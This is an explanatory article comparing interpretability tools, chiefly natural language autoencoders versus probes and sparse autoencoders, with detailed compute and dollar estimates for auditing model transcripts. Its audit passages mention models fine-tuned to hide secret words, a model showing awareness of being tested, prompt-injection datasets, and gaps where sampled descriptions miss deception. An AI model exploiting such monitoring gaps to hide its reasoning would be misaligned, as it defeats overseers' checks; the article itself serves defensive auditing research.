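# The cost of training models to explain neural network activations

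## What activations are and which models are trained to explain them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, the intermediate results are long lists of numbers that no person can read directly. Researchers have built tools for interpreting these numbers. The simplest need no training, while the most elaborate, natural language autoencoders, need two more language models to cover a single layer. One is as large as the network under study, and the other is about two-thirds its size.

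### A sentence passes through a transformer

A transformer, the standard design for language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word is one token, the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has eight tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called the token's embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

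The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "is" can take in information about "Dallas" and "capital". A feed-forward step then processes each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of that stream at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by its unembedding matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Austin" should score highest.

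To reach that answer, the model first has to identify Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5. An internal component associated with Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that component and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An explanation of activations should reveal intermediate steps like this one, which existed only in the activations.

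The first difficulty is the amount of data. A 32-layer model produces 256 activations, or about a million numbers, for a sentence of just eight tokens. All the methods below start from one or more of these vectors and do not change the target model, which is the network that produced them.

### Lenses and probes

The logit lens requires no training or labels. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the model's own unembedding matrix, as though the network ended there, and converts the result to a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Applying it to each layer in turn on the Dallas sentence might show the probability of "Texas" rising first, then "Austin" overtaking it in later layers.

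The logit lens can fail because a middle layer may not store information in the format that the last layer uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, uses a trained affine map (one matrix and one constant vector) for each layer. It was more reliable than the logit lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Both lenses output only a ranking of single tokens, so they can show that an activation points towards "Texas" but not whether Texas is the subject of the question, a guess about the user or a step in a calculation.

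A linear probe trains one vector for one property. The researcher collects activations and labels each of them, for instance by whether the text concerns Texas, and then fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out close to 1 for activations $h$ with the property and close to 0 for the rest. ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) On Llama-3.1-8B that is 4,097 numbers to learn. With so few, a probe has little room to "find" something that the activation does not hold.

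A probe can detect only the property its training labels describe, so a second property needs a second probe. Bau Lab, a research group that teaches these methods, also cautions that a probe's results may not reflect how the model works on its original task. A property can be easy to read from an activation even if later parts of the network don't use it.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

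Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do away with the labels. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through some restricted code. In an SAE the code is a long list of features of which only a few may be active at once:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the ReLU function sets negative strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation $h$ as $\hat h$, a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Training minimises the gap between $h$ and $\hat h$ while keeping few features active. The reason for this design is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a single neuron takes part in many of them. A dictionary of 32,768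 features for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 268 million weights.

An SAE turns an activation into a short list of numbered features with their strengths. A person or another language model then has to name each feature, usually by looking at the passages on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld point out that SAE training does not reward readable features, since unreadable ones could achieve the same loss, and that naming is both the slowest and the least reliable stage. A name may describe something merely correlated with what the feature does. Still, an SAE can find a concept that no researcher thought to look for, which a probe cannot. If no feature in the SAE's dictionary represents a concept, however, the concept is missing from the list or appears only as a scatter of loosely related features.

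A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it learns to predict a network component's output from that component's input. Its features therefore describe part of the network's computation and not just its state. The Texas component in the Dallas experiment was a feature of a cross-layer transcoder, which spans many layers and stands in for part of the original model while researchers trace which features contribute to which. Šekrst and Geld are right to caution that the trace mainly describes this substitute. The explanation does have an independent check, because the switch to "Sacramento" happened in the original model, but tracing also takes a good deal of human work for every prompt.

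### Activation oracles

Lenses, probes and SAEs return tokens, scores or numbered features, while a language model that accepts activations as input can return sentences. The version that takes the least compute again requires no training. This technique, called Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a prompt for the unmodified target model, which then describes it. Researchers can also fine-tune the model for this task by training it further on examples, which produces an activation oracle (AO).

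Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build the oracle's prompt from the number of the layer, a row of placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary English, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's first layers have begun to process the prompt, at layer 1, the method adds one activation $v_i$ at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

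Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at that position. The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ but sets its length to 1, and the factor in front scales it to the length of $h_i$. This rescaling lets the same oracle handle activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjustment.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples from three sources. The first is a dataset by Pan and colleagues of conversations in which the target model has instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle has to answer questions about that behaviour from the activations alone. The second source is seven existing classification datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions. The third is a context-prediction task, in which the oracle receives activations from a run of up to 20 tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after it. This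 task can use any text without labels, because the answers are already in the text. Karvonen and colleagues train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights alongside the frozen ones, which keeps the training cost low for a method that involves a whole language model.

Once an oracle is trained, a researcher can ask it a question about activations instead of collecting labels to train a probe. The oracle can sometimes recover information that appears nowhere in the text. For example, given activations from a model fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it, the oracle can in some cases name the word when asked.

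It is difficult to tell whether an oracle's answer reflects a conclusion the target model reached or one the oracle reached itself. Anthropic's post on activation oracles gives the example of a target model that represents several details about a user without connecting them. An oracle trained to guess demographics might combine the details itself and answer that the user is Irish, a conclusion the target never reached. A related problem is text inversion. An activation contains much of the nearby text, so the oracle may simply recover that text and answer as any reader of it would. Anthropic also notes that oracles are not exhaustive, because they only answer the questions they are asked.

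That limit comes from supervision. A method is supervised if its training examples include the right answer about what an activation contains, and unsupervised if the training signal comes only from the activations or the surrounding text. Probes are supervised, while SAEs are not. Activation oracles mix the two, but they learn to answer questions from the labelled examples. Researchers can write these labels only where they already know what the activation should contain, for example because they wrote the target's instructions themselves, and have to hope that the oracle generalises to everything else.

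### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, describe a design that sits between the SAE and the oracle. It comes from Transluce, a research laboratory, and joins a sparse encoder to a language-model decoder. The encoder compares each activation $a$ with 32,768 learned directions, which the paper calls concepts, keeps the 16 strongest and turns them back into a vector:

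$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder, a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, receives $a'$ and a question, but not the original activation. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to select concepts that will be useful whatever the question is.

Huang and colleagues train in two stages, first unsupervised and then supervised. In the first stage, they train the encoder and decoder together on web text cut into stretches of 48 tokens. The target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations of tokens 17 to 32 into concepts, and the decoder predicts the remaining 16 tokens from those concepts. Over long runs many concepts stop firing (nearly a third after 72 million tokens), and reviving them requires an extra loss term. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder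 and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as marital status. To test whether joint training matters, they also tried a frozen encoder with the weights of the best SAE they had trained on the same web text, and this version performed poorly.

A reader can check the decoder's answers against the concepts active in the sparse middle stage. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder about 50 harmful requests that the target had refused, it cited legal liability as the motive in about half of the cases, although the target itself usually cites the user's safety. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts. This gives the liability explanation some support, but the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may well be active on many prompts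 unrelated to liability.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), like an SAE, encodes an activation so that it can be rebuilt from the code, but the NLA's code is English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design at about the same time. In an NLA, the activation verbalizer (AV) turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor (AR) turns the text back into an activation.

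1. The frozen target model processes a passage of text. The researchers take the activation $h$ at one token and one layer, $l$, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
2. The AV is a full copy of the target. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains one special token. The activation, multiplied by a large constant, takes the place of that token's embedding.
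3. The AV writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all.
4. The AR is a copy of the target cut off after layer $l$. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map converts its activation at the last token into a prediction of $h$.
5. The squared distance between prediction and original trains the AR by ordinary regression. The same distance with a minus sign is the AV's reward.

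Averaged over activations and over the descriptions that the AV might write for them, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The usual measure of quality, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), compares this loss with the error of a system that ignores its input and always guesses the mean activation $\bar h$:

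$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the mean leaves an average error of 0.5 and the NLA leaves 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Exact recovery gives 1.

The AV needs reinforcement learning because its descriptions are made of discrete tokens, and the AR's error cannot be backpropagated through them. For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, which samples several descriptions of the same activation and reinforces the ones that score above the rest of the group. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use the same method on the open model Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, sampling eight descriptions per activation. Much of the computation therefore goes into descriptions that serve only for comparison.

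Both halves of an NLA, the AV and the AR, are large. *NLA Models*, the collection of trained NLAs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists an AV of 71 billion parameters and an AR of 47 billion for layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B. For layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B, it lists an AV of 27 billion and an AR of 19 billion.

Two copies of the target do not learn this task without preparation. The AV has never been given a layer-$l$ activation in place of a word embedding, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The AV then learns to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the AR learns to produce the activation from the list. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement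 learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. The gains are roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before.

The warm start also keeps the text in English. The loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true, so the AV and AR could settle on a private code, or the AV could copy out the original passage, which would also let the AR rebuild the activation. In early runs without a warm start, some NLAs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. During reinforcement learning, a Kullback–Leibler penalty helps keep the text readable by penalizing the AV more the further its token probabilities move from those of the warm-started version. The AV can't copy a whole passage, because the training passages are longer than the 500 or so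 tokens available to it, but it does sometimes quote parts. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that long training makes this problem worse, because the AV replaces details that would help a human investigator with details that help the AR.

The training is unsupervised in the sense that no one labels what the activations contain and the reward depends only on reconstruction. But the AV first learns to write from another model's guesses about what the target model is probably computing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not measured.

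Unlike an oracle, an NLA can describe an activation without being asked a question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. NLA descriptions of its activations kept referring to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. It is hard to think of a question that would have led an oracle to reveal this, and an oracle asked directly about Russian might have said yes only because the question suggested it. With the AR, researchers can also edit a description and use the edit to change the target's activation. In an experiment with a rhyming couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, ran both versions through the AR and added the difference between the results to the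 target's activation. The model then changed its rhyme accordingly about half of the time.

The standard NLA reads one token at one layer and misses whatever the model stores elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing have built a version that reads 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, though its AR still reconstructs a single layer. Unlike an SAE feature, a sentence in an NLA's description can't be traced back to a part of the activation. Descriptions also often include specific false claims, which researchers call confabulation. Reconstruction does little to prevent this, because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early sign of this from Chalnev's system, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took the figure mostly as confirmation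 that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model with little loss of FVE, so a laboratory need not train a new one for every small revision. But an NLA is far larger than a linear probe. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B has about eight thousand trained parameters, while the NLA for one layer of the same model has 118 billion. The probe scores a property that somebody chose in advance, and the NLA produces several paragraphs of text, some of it wrong, about whatever it picks up.

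## Estimating the cost: training, layers and tokens

Running a language model is mostly matrix multiplication, so the compute it needs is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass (using the model without training it) takes about $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on its weights. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes about $6N$ operations per token.

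The example here is Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 25.6 billion parameters outside the embedding table and 1.416 billion inside it, or 27 billion in total. At two operations per parameter, a forward pass takes about 54 billion operations per token. Each activation has 5,376 numbers, which is consistent with the reported size of the embedding table. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) takes a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens from the code of Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model in the same family, and 262,144 times 5,376 is 1.409 billion.

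### One step of NLA training

During reinforcement learning, each description token passes through the AV three times and the AR once. The AR here is two-thirds the size of the target model.

| Work | Operations per description token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AV writes the description | $2N$ | 14% |
| A frozen copy of the warm-started AV scores it for the Kullback–Leibler penalty | $2N$ | 14% |
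| The AV learns from the reward | $6N$ | 43% |
| The AR rebuilds the activation and learns from its error | $6 \times \tfrac{2}{3}N = 4N$ | 29% |

The AR's forward pass counts only once because it supplies both the AV's reward and the AR's own error. If a step uses $B$ activations, with $K$ descriptions of $T$ tokens for each, and the AR is a fraction $f$ of the target's size, the cost is

$$C_{\text{step}} \approx BKT\,(10+6f)\,N \approx 14\,BKTN$$

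For Gemma, with eight descriptions of 500 tokens, this comes to 1.5 quadrillion operations per activation. A finished AV could describe 56 activations with the same amount of computation.

The formula leaves out the compute needed to run the target model over the text up to the chosen layer. This adds only about 2 per cent in Bazzani and Mossing's setup, which limits passages to 300 tokens and descriptions to 150.

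Their main run used 256 activations per step, eight descriptions of each and 500 steps, which makes up to 154 million description tokens. For a target model with 8 billion parameters, that takes about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The run followed a warm start, which used half a million descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Supervised training on these takes about $10N$ operations per token ($6N$ for the AV and $4N$ for the AR) and uses one description per activation instead of eight, so it adds roughly a third of the reinforcement-learning compute.

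The same recipe on Gemma with 500-token descriptions would take $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about eleven times as many. The larger target accounts for a factor of 3.4 and the longer descriptions for a factor of 3.3. Layer depth matters much less. For a layer a third of the way up, an AR one-third the size of the target would lower the 14 in the formula only to 12.

The number of steps needed depends partly on what the NLA is for. All of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, descriptions got better at revealing secret words but worse at revealing when a book was written or how the target had solved a maths problem. For the last two uses, stopping at step 100 would save four-fifths of the reinforcement-learning cost and produce a better NLA.

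Training only LoRA adapters also saves some arithmetic. The frozen weights no longer need gradients of their own, although the error still has to pass back through them, so training takes about $4N$ operations per token instead of $6N$. This reduces the NLA's total from $14N$ to about $10.7N$ for each token of each description. An activation oracle trained this way needs far less compute because it has no reconstructor and no group of competing answers. It takes about $4N$ operations for each token of question and answer, while an NLA with all its weights trained and groups of eight takes $112N$ for each token of description length.

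### Layers, versions and the size of the explainer

An NLA covers one layer of one target, so the full training bill also depends on the number of layers $L$ and the number of target versions $V$ that get an NLA of their own:

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx VL\,(10\,A_wT + 14\,AKT)\,N$$

Here $A_w$ is the number of activations in the warm start and $A$ the number in reinforcement learning.

Covering 28 layers with separate NLAs would cost 28 times as much as covering one. Bazzani and Mossing's multilayer AV reads 28 layers at once by giving each a slot in its prompt. The 27 extra prompt tokens add at most about a fifth to the AV's computation for a 150-token description. However, this doesn't produce full explanations of all 28 layers, because training rewards the AV for describing other layers only when that helps the AR rebuild layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rebuilding five layers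 and found no clear benefit. The choice of layer affects what the descriptions mention, and an auditor who wants a full account of a different layer still has to pay to train another NLA.

The number of versions is easier to keep down, since light fine-tunes of a target can share its NLA. Of the four models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, only the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, showed a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) tested reuse on twelve copies, each fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The original AVs, without further training, named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. On identical prompts containing none of the words, they named the copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another copy's word at 2.8 per cent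 at most, so they can't have got it from the text. Torrielli and colleagues point out that training a new AV for each copy would cost more than the audit. For budgeting, $V$ should therefore count substantially retrained models but not light fine-tunes, though it is unclear how much retraining makes a new NLA necessary.

The AV can also be a different model from the target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an adapter that feeds activations to a separate language model, the decoder. The adapter first trains alone, with the decoder frozen, and then trains together with a LoRA on the decoder. The cost depends mostly on the size of the decoder rather than the target. A decoder with 4 billion parameters would use 4 trillion operations to write a 500-token description, compared with 27 trillion for a copy of Gemma-3-27B.

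### Explaining one activation

After training, each method's design determines how much compute it needs. These figures exclude the compute the target model uses to produce the activation.

| Method | Calculation | Operations per activation | Compared with the target's pass over one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | $2 \times 5{,}376$ | 11,000 | one five-millionth |
| SAE encoder, 65,536 features | $2 \times 5{,}376 \times 65{,}536$ | 0.7 billion | 1.3% |
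| NLA description, 130 tokens | $130 \times 2N$ | 7 trillion | 130 times |
| NLA description, 500 tokens | $500 \times 2N$ | 27 trillion | 500 times |

The AV is as large as the target, so each token of a description takes as much compute as one pass through the target. The figure of 500 tokens comes from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Torrielli and colleagues measured an average of 130, with a maximum of 150, for the AVs released with that paper, including Gemma's. Anyone using those models can divide the running costs below by almost four. Also running the AR, to check how closely it can reconstruct the activation from the description, adds about two-thirds more compute. The AV's instructions add almost nothing, because they come before the activation in the prompt and the software can process them once and reuse the result.

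An NLA and an SAE differ much less in training compute than in running compute. The SAE in the table has 705 million weights, including the decoder, so training it on one activation takes 4.2 billion operations, less than a tenth of what the target used to produce that activation. Training an SAE on a billion activations would take about $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations in total, nearly all of them in the target. By the earlier estimate, the Gemma NLA needs about three times that, though its reinforcement learning uses only 128,000 activations. After training, generating one NLA description takes about 38,000 times as many operations as a pass through the SAE encoder.

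### Covering a transcript

For a transcript with $p$ positions to describe at each of $L$ layers, the running cost is

$$C_{\text{run}} \approx 2N\,T\,p\,L$$

Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer, with 500 tokens per description, requires generating 5 million tokens, which takes $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations. A probe could score the whole transcript in about 108 million operations, a tiny fraction of what the target model uses to process a single token.

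Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token of a production reinforcement-learning run, and impractical to describe every token of even a single transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The arithmetic strongly supports the first claim. A model in reinforcement learning uses at least $8N$ of compute per token ($2N$ to generate it and $6N$ to learn from it), while a 500-token description takes $1{,}000N$. Describing every token would therefore take about 125 times as much compute as the run itself, or 33 times with 130-token descriptions. An SAE encoder would add about 0.3 per cent to the run's compute.

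The ten-thousand-token figure depends more on budget. A laboratory could certainly generate 5 million tokens for one transcript it was worried about, but doing so for thousands would be expensive, and production audits often involve transcripts much longer than ten thousand tokens.

Auditors can save compute by describing only some positions. Torrielli and colleagues first described every position in four collections of short transcripts, producing 4.7 million descriptions, and had another model judge whether each one concerned the threat under audit. They then trained a simple ranker on those judgements. The ranker uses only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message, the reply or the template between them, so it doesn't require running the target model. They counted an audit as successful if it found at least one relevant description.

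| Collection | Success with the ranker's top 5% of positions, as a share of success with all positions | Same, with a random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection (instructions hidden in data) | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Secret-word models | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Tensor Trust (human-written attacks on a model guarding an access code) | 100% | 100% |

The ranker reached only 81.3 per cent on a fourth collection, Liars' Bench. Torrielli and colleagues say this is because evidence of deception is spread over the whole conversation. The ranker gave no benefit on Tensor Trust, because most positions already produced a relevant description.

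If this held for a 10,000-token transcript, describing 5 per cent of positions would take 500 descriptions of 130 tokens each, reducing the generated tokens from 5 million to 65,000. But the median transcripts in these collections had between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5 per cent meant four to thirteen positions. The ranker also learned from transcripts that the researchers had already described in full, so an auditor facing a new kind of threat would first have to describe at least a sample of transcripts in full.

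Describing a random sample of tokens can miss relevant passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each transcript to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. In one scenario, the descriptions showed this awareness less often than the model's written text did, probably because the relevant passage was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. However, even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it, so a better sample might not have helped.

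Averaging neighbouring activations also reduces the number of descriptions needed. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA to describe the mean of up to 256 neighbouring activations. With windows of 16, a 10,000-token transcript needs 625 descriptions. Whether this works depends on how many tokens the information spans. When the target model had invented a fact, wider windows made the invention easier to detect until they were longer than the invented passage. Secret words showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, and every increase in width made them harder to recover.

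### What operation counts leave out

Hardware rarely runs at its rated speed. An H100, a common data-centre chip from Nvidia, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so in theory it could describe the 10,000-token transcript in four and a half minutes. But to generate one token, the chip has to read all of the AV's weights from memory, which takes about 16 milliseconds for Gemma's 54 gigabytes. Writing the descriptions one at a time would therefore take 22 hours. With batching, the chip uses each reading of the weights for many descriptions, and the time falls towards the theoretical figure. These memory reads also slow training, so writing descriptions, which accounts for 14 per cent of training operations, can take up a much larger share of training time.

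A timed run gives some idea of how far actual speed can fall below rated speed. For *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, the Hugging Face user ceselder trained LoRA adapters for a model of Gemma's size on six B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Each step took about 440 seconds for 504 activations, with eight descriptions per activation, according to a part of the page that ceselder labels as "Claude-slop". The training penalised descriptions longer than 192 tokens. If the descriptions were about that long, a step took $2.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or about 4 per cent of what six B200s could do in that time at their rated speed. The estimate is rough, but a budget based on rated speed could easily be too low by a factor of ten or more.

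Memory sets a minimum number of chips, however fast they are. With a standard optimiser, full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages. That makes 432 gigabytes for Gemma's AV and 304 for its 19-billion-parameter AR. The frozen copy of the AV adds 54, bringing the total to 790 gigabytes. This would almost fill ten 80-gigabyte H100s before any training data was loaded. LoRA training needs far less memory, which is usually a better reason to use it than the reduction in arithmetic.

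The $2N$ rule also leaves out attention, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. This hardly matters for descriptions of a few hundred tokens, but it can matter when the target processes long transcripts. Gemma 3 limits the growth by using five layers with a short attention window for every layer that attends to the whole text.

For a mixture-of-experts target, $N$ should count only the active parameters when estimating operations, because each token passes through only some of the parameters. All of the parameters still take up memory. A 500-token description from a copy of such a target still takes 500 target passes, but each pass requires fewer operations. The compute for a probe or an SAE depends on the width of the activation, so it doesn't fall in the same way. If a target of Gemma's width had 3 billion active parameters, the SAE encoder would add about 12 per cent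 to the target's compute instead of 1.3 per cent.

### One-off and recurring costs

Storage adds little to the cost of training an NLA but can add a lot for an SAE. A Gemma activation takes about 10.8 kilobytes in 16-bit numbers, so the 128,000 activations for a reinforcement-learning run like Bazzani and Mossing's would fit in 1.4 gigabytes. A billion activations for an SAE would take 10.8 terabytes for each layer, unless the researchers produced them during training and threw them away. Keeping activations from live traffic adds a recurring cost, since every 10,000 tokens take another 108 megabytes per layer.

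Labels are the main one-off cost of a probe. A label that describes a text, for instance that it concerns Texas, stays correct when a new version of the target comes out, so the researcher only has to run the texts through the new model and refit the probe. A label that describes the target's own behaviour, such as whether it made up a citation, applies only to the version that produced the text. NLAs need no labels of this kind, but they do need the warm-start descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing also trained for 50 extra steps that rewarded true claims. Claude Opus 4.8 graded a group of descriptions for each activation, a one-off cost of 12,800 gradings.

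Operation counts omit the recurring work of reading the descriptions. Five million tokens are roughly 3.75 million words, which would take a person 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even 50 descriptions of 500 tokens take an hour and a quarter. A language model about as large as the AV can read the descriptions instead, using about as many operations as it took to write them, but someone then has to check its work. For their study of test awareness, two NLA authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and found that the automatic grader agreed with them 97 per cent of the time.

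### When one explainer costs less than many probes

A probe answers one question, while an NLA description can bear on any number of them. Suppose an explainer costs $E$ to train and $c$ per transcript to run and read, and a labelled probe costs $P$. For $n$ transcripts, the explainer becomes the cheaper choice once the number of properties to check exceeds

$$m^{*} = \frac{E + nc}{P}$$

This treats a probe's running cost as zero, which is close to true if the target is running anyway.

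These estimates are based on assumed prices of \$3 per GPU-hour (one chip for one hour) and \$30 per hour of a person's time. A probe needs 1,000 labels at 30 seconds each, so $P$ is \$250. The published NLA run on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100s, so $E$ is \$1,728. The auditor generates 500-token descriptions of 50 positions in each transcript, using H100s that reach 4 per cent of their rated speed. Writing the descriptions costs about 3 cents per transcript, and having a model of the same size read them costs about another 3 cents.

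| Situation | Cost of the explainer | Cost per probe | Properties needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, a model reads the descriptions | \$1,734 | \$250 | 7 |
| 100 transcripts, people read them | \$5,481 | \$250 | 22 |
| 1 million transcripts, a model reads them | \$57,978 | \$250 | 232 |
| 100 transcripts, a model reads them, and a model also labels the probe data for \$10 | \$1,734 | \$10 | 174 |

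The prices are only illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. An explainer makes financial sense for investigating a few transcripts for many possible problems, while probes are the obvious choice for monitoring a lot of traffic for a few known ones. The price of labels matters as much as the price of computation, and a team that trusts a language model to write its labels loses most of the financial reason to train an NLA. The length of the descriptions also matters when people read them. At 130 tokens per description, the break-even point falls from 22 properties to 11.

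The value of $E$ is probably too low, because it leaves out the warm start, failed runs and the researchers' time. If the real figure were five times higher, the first row would need 35 properties instead of 7. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that its largest explainers, with 27 billion parameters, train in about two hours on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At \$3 per chip-hour, that is \$24, much less than the cost of one hand-labelled probe. However, these explainers describe the features of an SAE, so someone has to train the SAE first.

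The calculation also assumes that the NLA's description will include a property if the activation contains it. A probe always returns a score for its property. A description may omit deception because the activation contains no sign of it, or only because the AV included other details that were more useful for reconstruction.

An activation oracle avoids that problem by taking questions, but it then has to answer one for every property. If an answer costs $a$ per transcript, the break-even point becomes

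$$m^{*} = \frac{E}{P - na}$$

With 100 tokens of question and answer per transcript, and the same prices, $a$ is about a hundredth of a cent. For a million transcripts, each property costs about \$110 with the oracle and \$250 with a hand-labelled probe, so the oracle can still pay for itself. Beyond about 2.2 million transcripts, asking the question costs more than building the probe, so the oracle is more expensive for any number of properties.

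## Reported costs of language-model explainers

### An NLA for one layer of Gemma-3-27B

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the hardware and duration of one training run, the reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA. It took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100s each, or 576 GPU-hours. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose from 0.38 to 0.71, which cut the unexplained variance by about half. The resulting NLA covers only layer 41.

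At their rated speed, sixteen H100s could perform about $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations in a day and a half. This is eleven times the earlier estimate for a run on Gemma with 128,000 activations and 500-token descriptions. Chips working at about a tenth of their rated speed would explain the gap, though the run may also have used more activations than the estimate assumed.

The 576 hours don't include the warm start, which produced the initial FVE of 0.38. In Bazzani and Mossing's smaller run, the warm start took about a third as many operations as the reinforcement learning. At the same ratio, the warm start here would add about 190 GPU-hours, and probably fewer, because supervised training doesn't generate text and uses the chips more efficiently.

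The warm-start descriptions may well cost more than the GPU time, so a budget that covers only GPU-hours could leave out most of the total. Karvonen and colleagues once paid OpenAI about \$1,000, or 1.7 cents per feature, for automatic explanations of 60,000 SAE features, which they hoped to use as training data for activation oracles. At the same price, half a million warm-start descriptions, the number Bazzani and Mossing used, would cost about \$8,300, while 576 GPU-hours cost \$1,728 at \$3 each. The comparison is loose because the prompts and the models that write the text differ.

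### What more training would buy

The roughly logarithmic growth that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed can be written, for $s$ training steps, as

$$\mathrm{FVE}(s) \approx a + b\ln s$$

Suppose the number of steps grew by a factor of $R$ over the part of the run that took Gemma's NLA from 0.38 to 0.71. Then $b\ln R = 0.33$, and reaching a higher value $F$ takes

$$m = R^{(F-0.71)/0.33}$$

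times as many steps as the original run. The table applies this to two assumed values of $R$, with every step costing the same.

| FVE to reach | Total H100-hours if $R = 100$ | Total H100-hours if $R = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (the actual run) | 576 | 576 |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| 0.90 | 8,200 | 31,000 |

These extrapolations are probably optimistic at the top end. FVE can't exceed 1, so the line must eventually flatten, and each further gain will then cost more than the formula predicts.

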